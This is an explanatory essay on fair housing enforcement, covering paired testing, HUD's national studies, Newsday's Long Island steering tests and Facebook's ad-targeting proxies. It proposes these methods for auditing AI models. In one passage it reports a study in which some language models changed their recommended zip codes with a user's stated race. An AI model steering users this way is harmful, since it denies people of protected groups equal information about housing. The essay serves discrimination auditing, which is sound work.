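# Fair Housing Enforcement as a Model for Auditing What AI Systems Show People

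## What fair housing law forbids and why it reaches what people are shown

Fair housing enforcement means finding and proving illegal discrimination in the sale, rental and advertising of homes. In the United States, it is based on the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Its best-known tool is the paired test, in which two testers, matched except for one trait such as race, approach the same landlord or agent, and an investigator compares how they are treated. Investigators later applied the idea to online advertising. Researchers are now trying it on conversational assistants, which use large language models (software that generates text) to answer requests, including requests for help finding somewhere to live.

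Lizzy Lee, who is white, and Liza Colpa, who is Hispanic, were one pair of testers for the Long Island newspaper Newsday. Each asked the same Century 21 agent for help finding a $500,000 house within 30 minutes of Bethpage, New York. Lee got 13 listings, all in Bethpage, where 86 percent of residents were white. Colpa got three in Bethpage and eight next door in Hicksville, which was 57 percent white. On average, Lee's listings were in census tracts that were 84 percent white and Colpa's were in tracts that were 65 percent white, according to Newsday's *They call it steering*.

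The agent denied steering. She told the paper that she does not look up the demographics of towns. She said it made sense to start in Bethpage with Lee, who had mentioned a husband with a job at a hospital there, and that she had not wanted to overwhelm Colpa with listings. Colpa's cover story gave her a mother in Bethpage, about a mile and a half from the hospital. Two fair housing experts reviewed the results for the paper. Robert Schwemm, a law professor, wrote that steering "seems clear". Fred Freiberg, who ran a testing organisation in New York, cited only "a concern about possible steering".

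### Why the victim does not notice

Neither woman could have learned this from her own meeting. Colpa received a list of houses, as she had asked, and only a comparison with Lee's list could show whether the two were treated differently. House hunters ordinarily meet agents one at a time, so nobody makes that comparison. Johnnie Mae Alston, a retired state worker who posed as a buyer for the same investigation, learned only afterwards how agents had treated her white counterparts. "I would have never known," she says in Newsday's *The perils of house hunting while black*.

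Housing discrimination was easier to recognize when landlords and agents turned people away outright, but such refusals have become much rarer. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reported on more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Minority testers could nearly always get an appointment and hear about at least one home, but they heard about fewer homes. Black homebuyers learned of 17.0 percent fewer than equally qualified white homebuyers, and Asian homebuyers of 15.5 percent fewer. The study found no significant difference for Hispanic homebuyers, but Hispanic renters heard about fewer units. The discrimination that remained by then largely affected what people got to see. Freiberg has compared it to a revolving door, through which people are "courteously escorted in, out of, and ultimately away from the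 desired housing".

This is a problem for any system that waits for complaints. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) shows that private fair housing groups and the Justice Department processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. The Alliance warns against taking this as evidence that discrimination fell, since funding cuts had forced some of the groups that take complaints to close temporarily. The count also leaves out complaints processed by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the main federal housing agency, and by the state and local agencies it funds, because HUD refused to share the data. More than 55 percent of the complaints concerned disability. Part of the reason may be that a tenant who is refused permission to install a ramp knows about the refusal, while a buyer who never hears about a town doesn't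 know there is anything to complain about. If so, the totals are a poor guide to how much steering goes on.

Statistics on who lives where do not show whether discrimination is happening today either. White and minority households differ on average in income, assets and debts, as Turner and colleagues point out, so a gap in where they live could come from their finances, current discrimination, or both. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning the white and minority testers the same finances.

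Victims of housing discrimination sometimes test for it themselves. In 2009, an apartment complex in La Crosse, Wisconsin, repeatedly told Marcus and Brenda Young, a Black couple, that it had no vacancies, although its own signs and advertisements suggested otherwise. A white friend called the office and was told that units were available. Brenda called fifteen minutes later and was told there were none. A fair housing group then sent two matched pairs of testers, with the same result both times. The case settled three years later for $47,500, according to HUD's *Fair Housing Enforcement Organizations Use Testing To Expose Discrimination* (2014). The Youngs had a white friend living in the building, who had recommended it to them, but most people have no one whose treatment they can readily compare with their own.

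Courts came to accept this sort of evidence even though testers lie to obtain it. In *Richardson v. Howard* (1983), the Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial because the trial judge had discounted a witness's testimony on the grounds that she was a professional tester who had only pretended to want an apartment. The court called testers' evidence "frequently valuable, if not indispensable". The federal government has run its own tests since 1992. By early 2025 it had used the evidence to resolve 111 cases, according to the Justice Department's *Fair Housing Testing Program*, and most of them concerned agents who misstated what was available or offered different terms.

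### What the Act prohibits

Congress passed the Fair Housing Act as Title VIII of the Civil Rights Act of 1968. The Act's protected characteristics were originally race, color, religion and national origin. Congress added sex in 1974, then disability and familial status (roughly, having or expecting a child under 18 in the household) in 1988.

The provisions that matter most for an audit are in section 804, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*. Its first paragraph makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home to someone because of a protected characteristic, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one. The last phrase is broad enough that it could cover an agent who never refuses to sell a client a house but keeps houses from the client by not mentioning their neighbourhood. In another Newsday test, an agent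 sent eight listings to a white tester and two to a Black tester. In Schwemm's view, the agent was making the missing houses "unavailable".

The Fair Housing Act has a separate paragraph on advertising, which forbids anyone to make or publish a notice, statement or advertisement about a home that indicates a preference or limitation based on a protected characteristic. The text addresses wording, such as "no children", but HUD reads it more broadly, so an advertisement with acceptable wording can still break the rule because of where it runs. HUD's *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act* (1989), in the Code of Federal Regulations, also counts as discriminatory the choice of media or locations that "deny particular segments of the housing market information about housing opportunities".

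The law also forbids telling any person, because of a protected characteristic, that a home is unavailable when it is available. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court read this as giving "any person" an enforceable right to truthful information about availability, and concluded that a Black tester who had received false information could sue in her own name.

Colpa got a list of three houses in Bethpage and Lee got a list of thirteen. Nobody told Colpa anything false about Bethpage, and the statute's ban on false statements does not obviously cover giving someone a shorter list. HUD's regulations do, because they also forbid "limiting information, by word or conduct" about suitably priced homes when the reason is a protected characteristic. But some of the wording most useful to an auditor comes from HUD rather than Congress, and courts no longer have to defer to an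 agency's reading of a statute, as HUD (2026) noted when it proposed to delete a different part of these regulations.

### Steering, treatment, impact and proxies

Steering means directing home seekers with equivalent needs to different areas because of a protected characteristic. If an agent sends a white couple to one town and a Hispanic couple with the same budget and wishes to another because of their ethnicity, the agent has steered both couples. HUD's regulations list examples of steering, including exaggerating a neighbourhood's drawbacks, failing to mention its attractions, and telling buyers that they would not be comfortable with its residents.

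Racial steering can occur even when a buyer is shown more listings than others. When two Newsday testers asked for $400,000 houses near Brentwood, a mostly Hispanic community, the Black tester got 37 listings and the white tester got 11. Of the Black tester's listings, 27 were in and around Brentwood, and the agent told him that her clients there were the nicest people. The white tester got no listings in Brentwood, although he had asked about two houses there by name, and he received a text message about gang killings. Freiberg called the test a textbook example of racial steering, but an auditor who only counted listings would have concluded that the Black tester was treated better.

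Lawyers sort discrimination claims under two theories. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. For example, an agent shows a white renter two apartments but, because the next renter is Hispanic, tells her two hours later that nothing is available. Turner and colleagues describe a test that went much like this, though a single test cannot establish that ethnicity was the reason. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, whatever the intent. A landlord who accepts only tenants with full-time jobs may shut out many disabled renters without intending to. The rule is justified, and the landlord may keep it, if it serves a real and legitimate need that no less harmful rule would meet. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Act in 2015, and in January 2026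 HUD proposed removing its regulations on them.

A proxy is an unprotected characteristic that reveals enough about a protected one to stand in for it. Zip code is the standard example. A landlord who advertises only in zip codes where nearly everyone is white comes close to selecting tenants by race without mentioning it.

Scholars disagree about how closely a variable must track race to count as a proxy for it. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, calls the definition "far from obvious" and lists income and prior arrests among the variables that people call proxies because they correlate strongly with race. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) use a narrower definition, under which a neutral practice is proxy discrimination only when it is useful to the discriminator partly because it falls harder on a protected group. Under that definition, a landlord who checks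 income to see whether applicants can pay the rent is probably not engaging in proxy discrimination, however strongly income and race correlate in that city. The definition also doesn't require intent, so it can cover a firm whose program looks for whatever predicts profit and settles on a stand-in for race because race happens to predict profit.

Scholars also disagree about which legal theory covers proxies. Prince and Schwarcz class proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) put the direct use of correlated proxies under disparate treatment in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, a study of language models as housing advisers. The classification matters because, under HUD's regulations, a defendant can justify a disparate impact by showing a legitimate need, but that justification is no defence to a claim of intentional discrimination.

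### Ad platforms, listing sites and assistants

Software now does some of the showing that agents used to do, and it does it in different ways.

An ad on a platform such as Facebook reaches people in two stages. In targeting, the advertiser chooses who may see the ad, for instance adults within some distance of a building. The users who fit are the eligible audience. In delivery, the platform chooses which of those users see the ad. They are the actual audience, which can look quite different from the eligible one. In 2022, the government alleged that the algorithms Meta, Facebook's owner, used to choose who received housing ads relied partly on protected characteristics, and the company settled (Justice Department, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*).

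A user on such a platform has no way of noticing that she wasn't shown an ad for an apartment. Even if she learned of the ad, she could not tell whether the advertiser had excluded her or the platform had simply not shown it to her. The classic paired test does not help, because it begins with two people asking about a home that somebody has already seen advertised. Turner and colleagues list advertising among the things their method misses.

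On a listing site, the user sets an area and a price, and the site puts the matching homes in order. Two people who enter the same search at the same moment see the same page if the order follows a fixed rule, such as newest first, but they may see different pages if it follows a prediction of what each user will click on. A user can in principle reach every matching home by scrolling, but she cannot see anyone else's ranking or why a particular house is on page six of hers. If she gives up after the first page, that house is about as available to her as the Bethpage listings were to Colpa.

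A conversational assistant gives the user less information than either. She describes what she wants in her own words and gets back a few suggestions with reasons. Such assistants are already part of the housing market. Samad and colleagues note that people can now use the listing company Zillow's service inside OpenAI's ChatGPT. In their experiments, each answer consisted of five zip codes and some key terms to justify them. They found that in some models the zip codes changed with the race the user stated. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, have since been replaced by newer ones.

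A list of five zip codes leaves out most of a city the size of Chicago, and there are no further results to scroll through. The user also cannot see what the model has inferred about her. Samad and colleagues saw some of this by telling the models, in one version of the request, to infer the user's priorities and list them, but a person looking for a flat would not normally think to ask for that. She cannot know what someone else would have got for the same request, and she may get a different answer if she asks again.

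Agents can also treat buyers differently in what they say about listings. One Long Island agent gave her Black and white testers comparable listings in similar areas, but she advised only the white tester to follow the school bus and look at the mothers waiting on the corners. Both of Newsday's experts took this for coded talk about race. An AI assistant's answer also contains a good deal of commentary, and the wording changes each time. Testers of agents have mostly compared addresses, and auditors of ad platforms compare audiences, so it is an open question which of their methods would work for conversations.

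## How paired testing finds and measures different treatment

In the 1950s, when most of the United States had no law against housing discrimination, community groups and scholars began sending matched pairs of home seekers to landlords and agents to show how common it was. Once laws banned discrimination, the same groups realised that testers could also gather evidence for court. Researchers now run thousands of tests to estimate how often discrimination occurs across a whole market, while fair housing groups and government agencies run a few at a time to find out whether a particular landlord or agent discriminates.

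### Running a test

Sun Jung Oh and John Yinger describe the research version of paired testing in *Housing Discrimination Today* (2015), an issue of HUD's journal. The first step is choosing testers. In *Fair Housing Testing* (2015), Aranda and Sewell explain how the Urban Institute, the research organisation that ran HUD's last three national studies, chooses them. Coordinators reject anyone who works in the housing industry or has close family in it, and anyone who doubts they can stay objective. They match testers on age and gender and also consider temperament, so that an outgoing tester gets an outgoing partner. Testers then train for five or six hours and must complete a full practice test.

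For each real test, researchers randomly select a recently advertised home. A coordinator assigns each of the two testers a job, household and income, real or invented, to suit the home. Both incomes are high enough for the home, and HUD's national studies have always given the minority tester a slightly higher one, so that a lower income can't explain worse treatment. Both testers ask about the advertised home and then about similar ones. They avoid stating other preferences, because if only one asked to live near a park, the agent would have a reason to send the two to different areas. Newsday's testers left the choice of area more open. Some, for example, asked for $600,000 houses within an hour's commute of Manhattan.

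The testers contact the agent separately, close enough together that the same homes should be available but far enough apart to avoid suspicion. Most studies decide at random who goes first. In HUD's first national study, in 1977, Black testers always went first in rental tests and white testers in sales tests. If a home went off the market between visits, the second tester would hear about one fewer home. The fixed order could therefore have hidden some discrimination in rentals and exaggerated it in sales.

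After the visit, each tester fills in a form without talking to the other, and a manager checks it for mistakes. The form covers whether the tester got an appointment, whether the agent said the advertised home was available, how many other homes the agent mentioned and showed, the rent or price, the other terms, and how helpful the agent was. For studies of steering, testers collect as many addresses as they can. Because neither tester knows what the agent told the other, neither can adjust a report to create or remove a difference. An analyst compares the two forms only afterwards.

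In-person testing is expensive, and many researchers now email landlords instead, using names that suggest a race or ethnicity. They can assign a name to a message at random, which they cannot do with a tester's race. But, as Oh and Yinger point out, an email exchange covers little beyond the landlord's first reply. Other researchers, including Samad and colleagues, have applied the paired design to language models. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) does the same.

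### Counting the results

On any one outcome, an agent can favour the white tester, favour the minority tester or treat them alike. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the agent favours the white tester. The net measure is that share minus the share in which the agent favours the minority tester.

Suppose a city runs 100 tests on its landlords, each with one Black and one white tester. In 28 tests the white tester hears about more apartments, in 20 the Black tester does, and in 52 they hear about the same number. The gross measure is 28 percent and the net measure is 8 percentage points.

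Which figure is closer to the truth depends on why the 20 tests favoured the Black tester. An apartment may have been rented between the two visits, or an agent may have been in a hurry. Accidents like these happen to testers of any race, so if they explain those 20 tests, they probably also explain about 20 of the 28 that favoured the white tester. Discrimination would then account for about 8 tests, which matches the net measure, and the gross measure would be more than three times too high.

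But some landlords may have deliberately not told the white tester about apartments in mostly Black areas. That is steering as well, and the net measure subtracts it as if it were an accident. Here are two explanations that fit the same 100 tests:

| | Mostly accidents | Steering in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord favours white tester because of race | 8 | 18 |
| Landlord favours Black tester because of race | 0 | 10 |
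| Accident favours white tester | 20 | 10 |
| Accident favours Black tester | 20 | 10 |
| No difference | 52 | 52 |
| Gross measure | 28% | 28% |
| Net measure | 8 points | 8 points |

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by sending two testers of the same race, but not by running more tests of the same kind. With two testers of the same race, any difference in treatment would be accidental, so about 40 tests in 100 would come out unequal under the first explanation and about 20 under the second. HUD's 2000 study tried this on a small scale, in two metropolitan areas, by adding a third tester of the same race as one of the other two. According to Margery Austin Turner and Judson James, who edited HUD's journal issue, the results suggested that most and perhaps all of the treatment favouring minority testers was random. This is the main reason researchers now prefer the net measure,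 although Turner and colleagues still treat it as a lower bound because it may subtract some real discrimination.

The 8 points could also be luck. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks for this. It sets aside the 52 tests with no difference, since they give no information about direction. If race made no difference overall, each of the other 48 would be as likely to favour one tester as the other, like the toss of a coin. With *b* tests favouring the white tester and *c* favouring the Black tester, the statistic is

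(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (28 − 20)² / (28 + 20) = 64 / 48 ≈ 1.33

The usual cut-off for the statistic is 3.84, which chance alone would exceed only 5 percent of the time. Chance would produce a value of 1.33 or more about a quarter of the time, so the city could not conclude from its 100 tests that landlords favour white renters. If 1,900 tests split in the same proportions, the statistic would be about 25, which is too large to plausibly attribute to chance. HUD's national studies need so many tests because they find differences of about this size, 8 points.

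McNemar's test uses only which partner heard about more homes. To measure how many more, researchers average the difference between partners. In HUD's 2012 study, Black homebuyers heard of roughly half a home fewer per visit than their white partners, and Black renters roughly a fifth of a home fewer.

Combining several outcomes into one score is difficult. If an analyst counts every test in which the white tester did better on any outcome, random differences are more likely to affect the result. A test in which the white tester saw more apartments but the Black tester got a lower quote would count as favouring both. An analyst can instead count only the tests in which one tester did better on at least one outcome and the other did better on none, or can rank the outcomes and use the most important one on which the testers differed. Turner and James think all these methods have serious limitations.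 The 2012 study dropped the single score and reported seven outcomes separately, using the average numbers of homes recommended and shown to summarize how severe the differences were.

### HUD's 2012 study

HUD drew the sample for its 2012 study from online advertisements. Black homebuyers heard about fewer homes on average, but it was common for an agent to favour the minority tester. These are the study's overall figures for three of the comparisons, as Oh and Yinger report them:

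| Testers | White tester favoured | Minority tester favoured | Net measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white renters | 28.4% | 19.6% | 8.8 points |
| Hispanic and white renters | 28.9% | 18.9% | 10.0 points |
| Black and white homebuyers | 40.7% | 30.9% | 9.8 points |

An advocate could use paired tests to say that agents favour white homebuyers over Black ones in four cases out of ten, while an industry lobbyist could use the same tests to say that the difference is one in ten. The same-race tests of 2000 suggest that the lobbyist's figure is closer to the rate of discrimination per visit. But buyers usually visit more than one agent, so their chance of meeting discrimination during a search is higher than that.

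After the fieldwork, coders guessed each tester's race or ethnicity from the tester's name, a recording of the tester's voice and, for part of the exercise, a photograph. Minority testers whom the coders could readily identify faced more discrimination than those they took for white. This difference is difficult to attribute to random events, which should not depend on how easily an agent can tell a tester's race.

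HUD's four national studies used somewhat different methods, so comparisons between them are rough. In 30 percent of the 1977 rental tests with Black partners, agents told only the white tester that the advertised apartment was available, and the net measure was 19 points. By 2012, the figures were 5 percent and zero. The gap in how many homes agents showed to buyers changed much less. White homebuyers saw more homes than their Black partners in 38 percent of tests in 1977 and 37 percent in 2012, and the net measure went from 10 points to 9.

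### Measuring steering

To measure steering, analysts look up the neighbourhood of every home the agent recommended and compare the two testers' averages on some characteristic, which in HUD's studies is the white share of the population. In 2012, agents recommended homes in whiter areas to the white tester in 25 percent of the tests that paired white and Black homebuyers, and the net measure was 8 points. The figures were 16 percent and 4 points in 2000, and 6 percent and minus 6 points in 1989. This kind of steering seems to have grown while outright refusals declined.

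On average, however, the areas that agents recommended to white homebuyers were less than 2 percentage points whiter. The gap was about 17 points when agents showed the white tester whiter areas and 14 or 15 points when they showed the Black or Asian tester whiter areas, so over all the tests these gaps nearly cancelled out. Oh and Yinger add that homes in integrated neighbourhoods rarely appeared in the major newspapers from which earlier studies drew their samples, and that most of the homes agents recommended to anyone were in mostly white areas. The studies therefore measured steering in only one part of the market.

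An area's white share also doesn't measure what a buyer loses by moving there. In *Sorting or Steering*, Christensen and Timmins (2022) combined HUD's 2012 tests with detailed data on neighbourhoods in the 28 cities. They found that agents steered minority testers towards areas with weaker schools, less economic opportunity, more assaults and more pollution. They also calculated that, even if incomes and preferences were equal, steering alone could explain a disproportionate number of the minority households in high-poverty neighbourhoods.

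The size of these effects is in doubt. Chen, Gangji and colleagues (2024), in *The Many Misspellings of Albuquerque*, found two errors. The analysis was supposed to adjust for differences between cities, but many city names in the data were misspelled, and the software treated each spelling as a separate city. The original code also grouped testers listed as "other" with the white testers. Correcting either error changed several of the main results. The effects generally became smaller. Some effects for African Americans were no longer statistically significant, while some for Hispanic testers became significant. Many results also failed a stricter significance test that allowed for similarities among paired tests in the same city. Chen and colleagues still agreed with the overall finding of substantial discrimination, particularly against African Americans.

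### Newsday's 86 tests

Lee and Colpa, the two testers who asked about houses near Bethpage, were part of a three-year investigation that Newsday published in 2019 as *Long Island Divided*. Twenty-five testers with hidden cameras carried out 86 paired tests. White testers had Black partners in 39 of them, Hispanic partners in 31 and Asian partners in 16. Newsday used Zillow's daily records to confirm that the agents had houses to sell at the time.

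Newsday picked out the tests that appeared to show unequal treatment and sent summaries, transcripts and maps to Freiberg and Schwemm separately. It counted a test only if both saw evidence of a violation, and did not calculate a gross or net measure. By Newsday's count, Black testers met with unequal treatment in 49 percent of their tests, Hispanic testers in 39 percent and Asian testers in 19 percent. The last figure represents three tests out of 16, too few to say much about Asian buyers in general. In 21 of the 86 tests, or 24 percent, the listings suggested steering. In seven, agents set conditions for the minority tester that amounted to denying equal service. One agent refused to take a Black tester to see houses without a lender's preapproval, but had asked a white tester, who also had no preapproval, when she could start looking.

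Having two experts agree must have screened out some accidental differences, but Newsday's percentages do not subtract the tests in which an agent treated the white tester worse. They are therefore more comparable to HUD's 40.7 percent for Black homebuyers than to its net figure of 9.8 points. Comparing Newsday's 49 percent with that net figure would wrongly suggest that Long Island was five times worse than the country as a whole.

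The average number of listings does account for differences in both directions. White testers got 39 listings on average, and their Black partners got 26. In the tests with Hispanic testers, both groups averaged 42, although the experts had found unequal treatment in 39 percent of those tests. The count of listings missed some of the inequality, as it had in the Brentwood test.

### Objections and replies

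Researchers can match testers only on traits they know about. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, pointed out that a paired test therefore rests on the unverified assumption that any traits employers notice but researchers miss are distributed the same way in both groups. Heckman, an economist, was writing about hiring, but the argument applies to any decision in which someone assesses an applicant.

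Even when Black and white testers make equally good impressions on average, a paired test can falsely indicate discrimination or miss it. Suppose a landlord scores each applicant's reliability in person and accepts anyone above a fixed cutoff. His scores for both groups of testers average one point above the cutoff, but the standard deviation is one point for white testers and two for Black testers. If the scores follow a bell curve, he rejects 16 percent of the white testers and 31 percent of the Black testers, even though he applies the same cutoff to everyone. If the testers' assigned profiles were weaker and both averages fell one point below the cutoff, he would accept 16 percent of the white testers and 31 percent of the Black testers, and would seem to prefer Black tenants.

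Heckman also wrote of the hiring studies' results that "only a zealot can see evidence in these data of pervasive discrimination". One pair of testers in Chicago applied for 35 jobs. Employers treated them alike 28 times, hired only the white tester five times and hired only the Black tester twice.

His criticism is weaker for housing. Yinger has argued that agents ask customers very few questions, so the testers' assigned profiles cover nearly everything an agent would want to know. HUD's 2000 study also recorded the testers' real incomes and education, and adjusting for them made little difference, although unrecorded traits could still matter. An agent's impression of a customer's character should have little bearing on whether an advertised apartment is still available. It could have more effect on how much time the agent spends showing homes, where most of the remaining differences are.

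Another worry is that testers who expect discrimination may ask fewer questions or mistake an agent's bad mood for hostility. In HUD's 1989 and 2000 studies, the trainers told testers what they were looking for. Keeping it secret would have been difficult, because the trainees could see the group's racial make-up and would have guessed. Some testers also needed the warning. In 1989, an agent saw a Black tester get out of a car, jumped into his own and drove away. Hidden cameras help limit the effect of testers' expectations, as do forms that ask for numbers and addresses. The 2012 results are also fairly reassuring. Expectations should affect a tester's opinion of an agent's helpfulness more than a count of homes, yet the study found significant differences in the counts and none in helpfulness.

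The national studies sample advertisements, so they also miss landlords who do not advertise. *Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use of Testing* (Freiberg and Squires, 2015) describes one who controlled hundreds of apartments in a mostly white part of the Bronx and filled vacancies through his white tenants. His manager told a white tester that "if you run ads, you get all kinds of things". When investigators arranged for Black testers to meet the manager, he told them he had nothing available.

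Pitingolo and Ross (2015), in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012*, dealt with part of this problem. They used the number of households that had recently moved in to estimate where homes had come onto the market, then gave more weight to tests in areas that the advertisements under-represented. The results hardly changed, but the reweighting corrects only for location. A landlord who avoids advertising may still behave differently from one across the street who advertises. HUD's 2000 study also sampled neighbourhood-level advertisements in its larger sites. This made no consistent difference in the rental tests, but the sales tests showed substantially more unequal treatment of Black buyers.

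Discrimination can also begin after the first visit, when most research tests have ended. In several New York cases that Freiberg and Squires describe, agents told both testers that someone had already applied for the only apartment. When the testers returned with spouses of their own race, agents told the white couples about several available apartments and the Black couples about none. The national studies would have recorded the first visits as equal treatment.

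Finally, a test that counts towards a market estimate may prove very little about the agent in it. Newsday tested each agent only once and acknowledged that this fell short of proving wrongdoing. In the example of 100 tests, under the first explanation, accidents alone favoured the white tester 20 times. At that rate, a landlord who never discriminates has a one-in-five chance of appearing to favour the white tester in a single test, but less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing so in three out of three. Enforcement agencies therefore usually test the same agent several times before they bring a case, and they let testers adapt to what the agent does. Researchers, by contrast, need to test many agents using an identical procedure. HUD's recent research contracts bar anyone from using the results as evidence against a particular landlord or agent, and investigators may use them only to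 decide whom to test next.

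## Ad targeting and the proxies that survive when protected traits are removed

Testers posing as home seekers can't ask about an ad they never see, so the first people to investigate housing ads on Facebook posed as advertisers. They bought ads, excluded a protected group from the audience, and checked whether Facebook approved the ads.

### Four ways to choose an audience

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, let advertisers choose an audience by attribute, by location, by uploading a list of people, or by asking for people who resembled those on a list. HUD described these tools in its *Charge of Discrimination* (2019), which accused the company of violating the Fair Housing Act.

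An advertiser could exclude all men or all women with one button, and could search hundreds of thousands of other attributes for groups to target or exclude. Some attributes named a group outright, such as "Christian", or came close, such as "moms of grade school kids". Excluding people interested in "service animal" or "accessibility" would probably remove many disabled users without mentioning disability.

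Advertisers excluded people by location by drawing a red line around part of a map. This recalls redlining, in which lenders and brokers marked off minority neighbourhoods and refused to serve them. In a segregated city, excluding a few neighbourhoods can remove most of a racial group from the audience.

An advertiser could also upload names, email addresses or phone numbers, which Facebook matched to its users to make a Custom Audience. The advertiser could then show an ad only to those people, or exclude them. A landlord whose past tenants and applicants were nearly all white could use this to reach a nearly all-white audience without anyone specifying race.

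A Lookalike Audience extends such a list, called the source audience. The advertiser picks a country and an audience size, from 1 to 10 percent of that country's population. Facebook then finds that many users who share "common qualities" with the people on the list, and it alone decides which qualities count. If the landlord uploads a list of his tenants, Facebook may add a great many more white people to his audience. The Bronx landlord who filled vacancies through his white tenants got a similar result by word of mouth, but an advertiser using Lookalike Audiences might not intend that result or even find out about it.

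### From ProPublica's test to the 2019 settlement

In October 2016, reporters at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing category. They aimed it at house hunters and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*. The ad did not offer an actual home, so it tested Facebook's approval process without denying anyone housing. Newspapers already screened housing ads for suspect wording, and The New York Times used software that flagged even the phrase "near churches" for human review. But checking an ad's wording misses an exclusion that the advertiser makes in the targeting settings.

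Facebook replied that an "Ethnic Affinity" was not the same as race. It did not ask users their race, and it assigned affinities based on the pages and posts they had liked. By that account, the category was a proxy for race that Facebook had built and offered to advertisers.

The next month, Facebook said it would stop advertisers from filtering housing, employment and credit ads by ethnicity, as the Associated Press reported in *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). A year later, ProPublica bought dozens of rental ads that excluded Black people, Jews, people interested in wheelchair ramps and other groups. Facebook then disabled the option to exclude people by ethnic affinity, according to Fortune's *Facebook Suspends Ad Targeting That Allows for Discrimination* (2017).

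The National Fair Housing Alliance and three of its local member groups copied the reporters' method, setting up fake housing companies to buy ads. By early 2018 Facebook had blocked exclusion by race, but the groups could still exclude "soccer moms", "parents with teenagers", people interested in disabled parking permits and people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network. When ProPublica (2018) ran its own tests, Facebook usually asked it to certify that its ad did not discriminate, but ProPublica was also able to exclude people interested in Telemundo.

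The groups sued in March 2018. Facebook called the suit meritless, but a year later it settled. In the National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019), the company agreed to build a separate set of screens for housing, employment and credit ads. Advertisers would have to declare such ads, and Facebook would look for any they failed to declare. The new screens had fewer targeting options:

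| Tool | What Facebook removed | What advertisers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | All choice | Advertise to every adult |
| Location | Zip codes | Choose a city, address or point on the map, with everything at least 15 miles around it |
| Attributes | Any option whose name described or suggested a protected class, and all exclusions | Include people by other attributes |
| Lookalike Audiences | Age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code and the "interested in" field as inputs, along with activity in Facebook groups | Find similar users by country, region, profession, field of study and other behaviour, such as the pages and apps they used |

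The terms did not restrict uploaded lists. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing but paid the groups $1.95 million and gave them $500,000 in advertising credit. It also agreed to let anyone search current housing ads, including people outside the advertiser's chosen audience. For three years, the groups could place test ads to check that Facebook was complying, and the company had to meet with the Alliance every six months.

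The settlement had two weaknesses. First, Facebook had to remove an attribute if its name suggested a protected class, so an attribute with a neutral name could stay even if hardly any of the users it selected were Black. Second, the new version of Lookalike Audiences no longer used a person's stated religion or gender but could still use the pages they visited. The parties apparently saw this risk, because Facebook agreed to study how the modified tool affected the gender balance of audiences, but they set no limit on how skewed an audience could be.

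HUD issued its charge nine days after the parties filed the settlement. The charge covered ad delivery and pricing as well as the targeting tools. HUD pointed out that, by Facebook's own audience statistics, the most popular pages differed sharply between protected groups. It argued that a system that grouped users by the pages they liked therefore "inevitably recreates groupings defined by their protected class". The charge gave no figures for how closely the groupings matched. Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the case, which ended HUD's administrative proceeding, according to HUD's *Notice of Election to Proceed in United States Federal District Court* (2019).

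### Testing the tool without the protected traits

Facebook named its modified tool Special Ad Audiences. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested whether it produced less skewed audiences than the original. They built source lists of known demographic make-up from voter records in New York and North Carolina, which give each voter's age and gender and, in North Carolina, race. From each list they created a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience, then showed both audiences the same generic ad for Google's search engine. Facebook's reports to advertisers gave the age and gender of the people who saw it.

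| Source list of 10,000 voters | Group counted | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | Women | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All men | Men | over 99% | over 95% |
| All aged 18–24 | Aged 18–24 | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| All aged 35–44 | Aged 35–44 | 54.8% | 36.1% |
| All aged 65 or over | Aged 65 or over | 66.4% | 48.5% |

Removing gender from the inputs barely affected the gender skew. Results were similar for lists that mixed men and women, with both tools' audiences following the make-up of the list. Sapiezynski and colleagues also describe the age skews as extremely similar, which holds for the youngest list, but in another ad's audience the share of people aged 65 or over fell by 18 points. The average age of that audience only fell from about 63 to 58, so the ad still went mostly to older people.

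Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers used its estimates of how many people in an audience it could reach in a day. They uploaded a list of 900,000 white voters in North Carolina. In their worked example, Facebook could reach 81,000 of those voters and 397,000 people in a Lookalike audience. When they excluded the white voters from the Lookalike audience, the estimate fell to 360,000. The missing 37,000 people must have been in both groups, so the Lookalike audience contained about 46 percent of the 81,000 white voters. They did the same with 900,000 Black voters and compared the percentages.

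The Lookalike audience built from 10,000 Black voters contained 61.0 percent of the large list of Black voters and 16.0 percent of the large list of white voters, a ratio of 3.8. The Special Ad audience, built without the profile fields, contained 62.3 and 12.3 percent, a ratio of 5.1, so removing the fields did not reduce the skew in that run. In repeat runs with 20 separate lists for each race, the Special Ad audiences were slightly less skewed than the Lookalike ones. Most people in these audiences were not on either large list, so the results suggest a racial skew in the whole audience but do not prove one.

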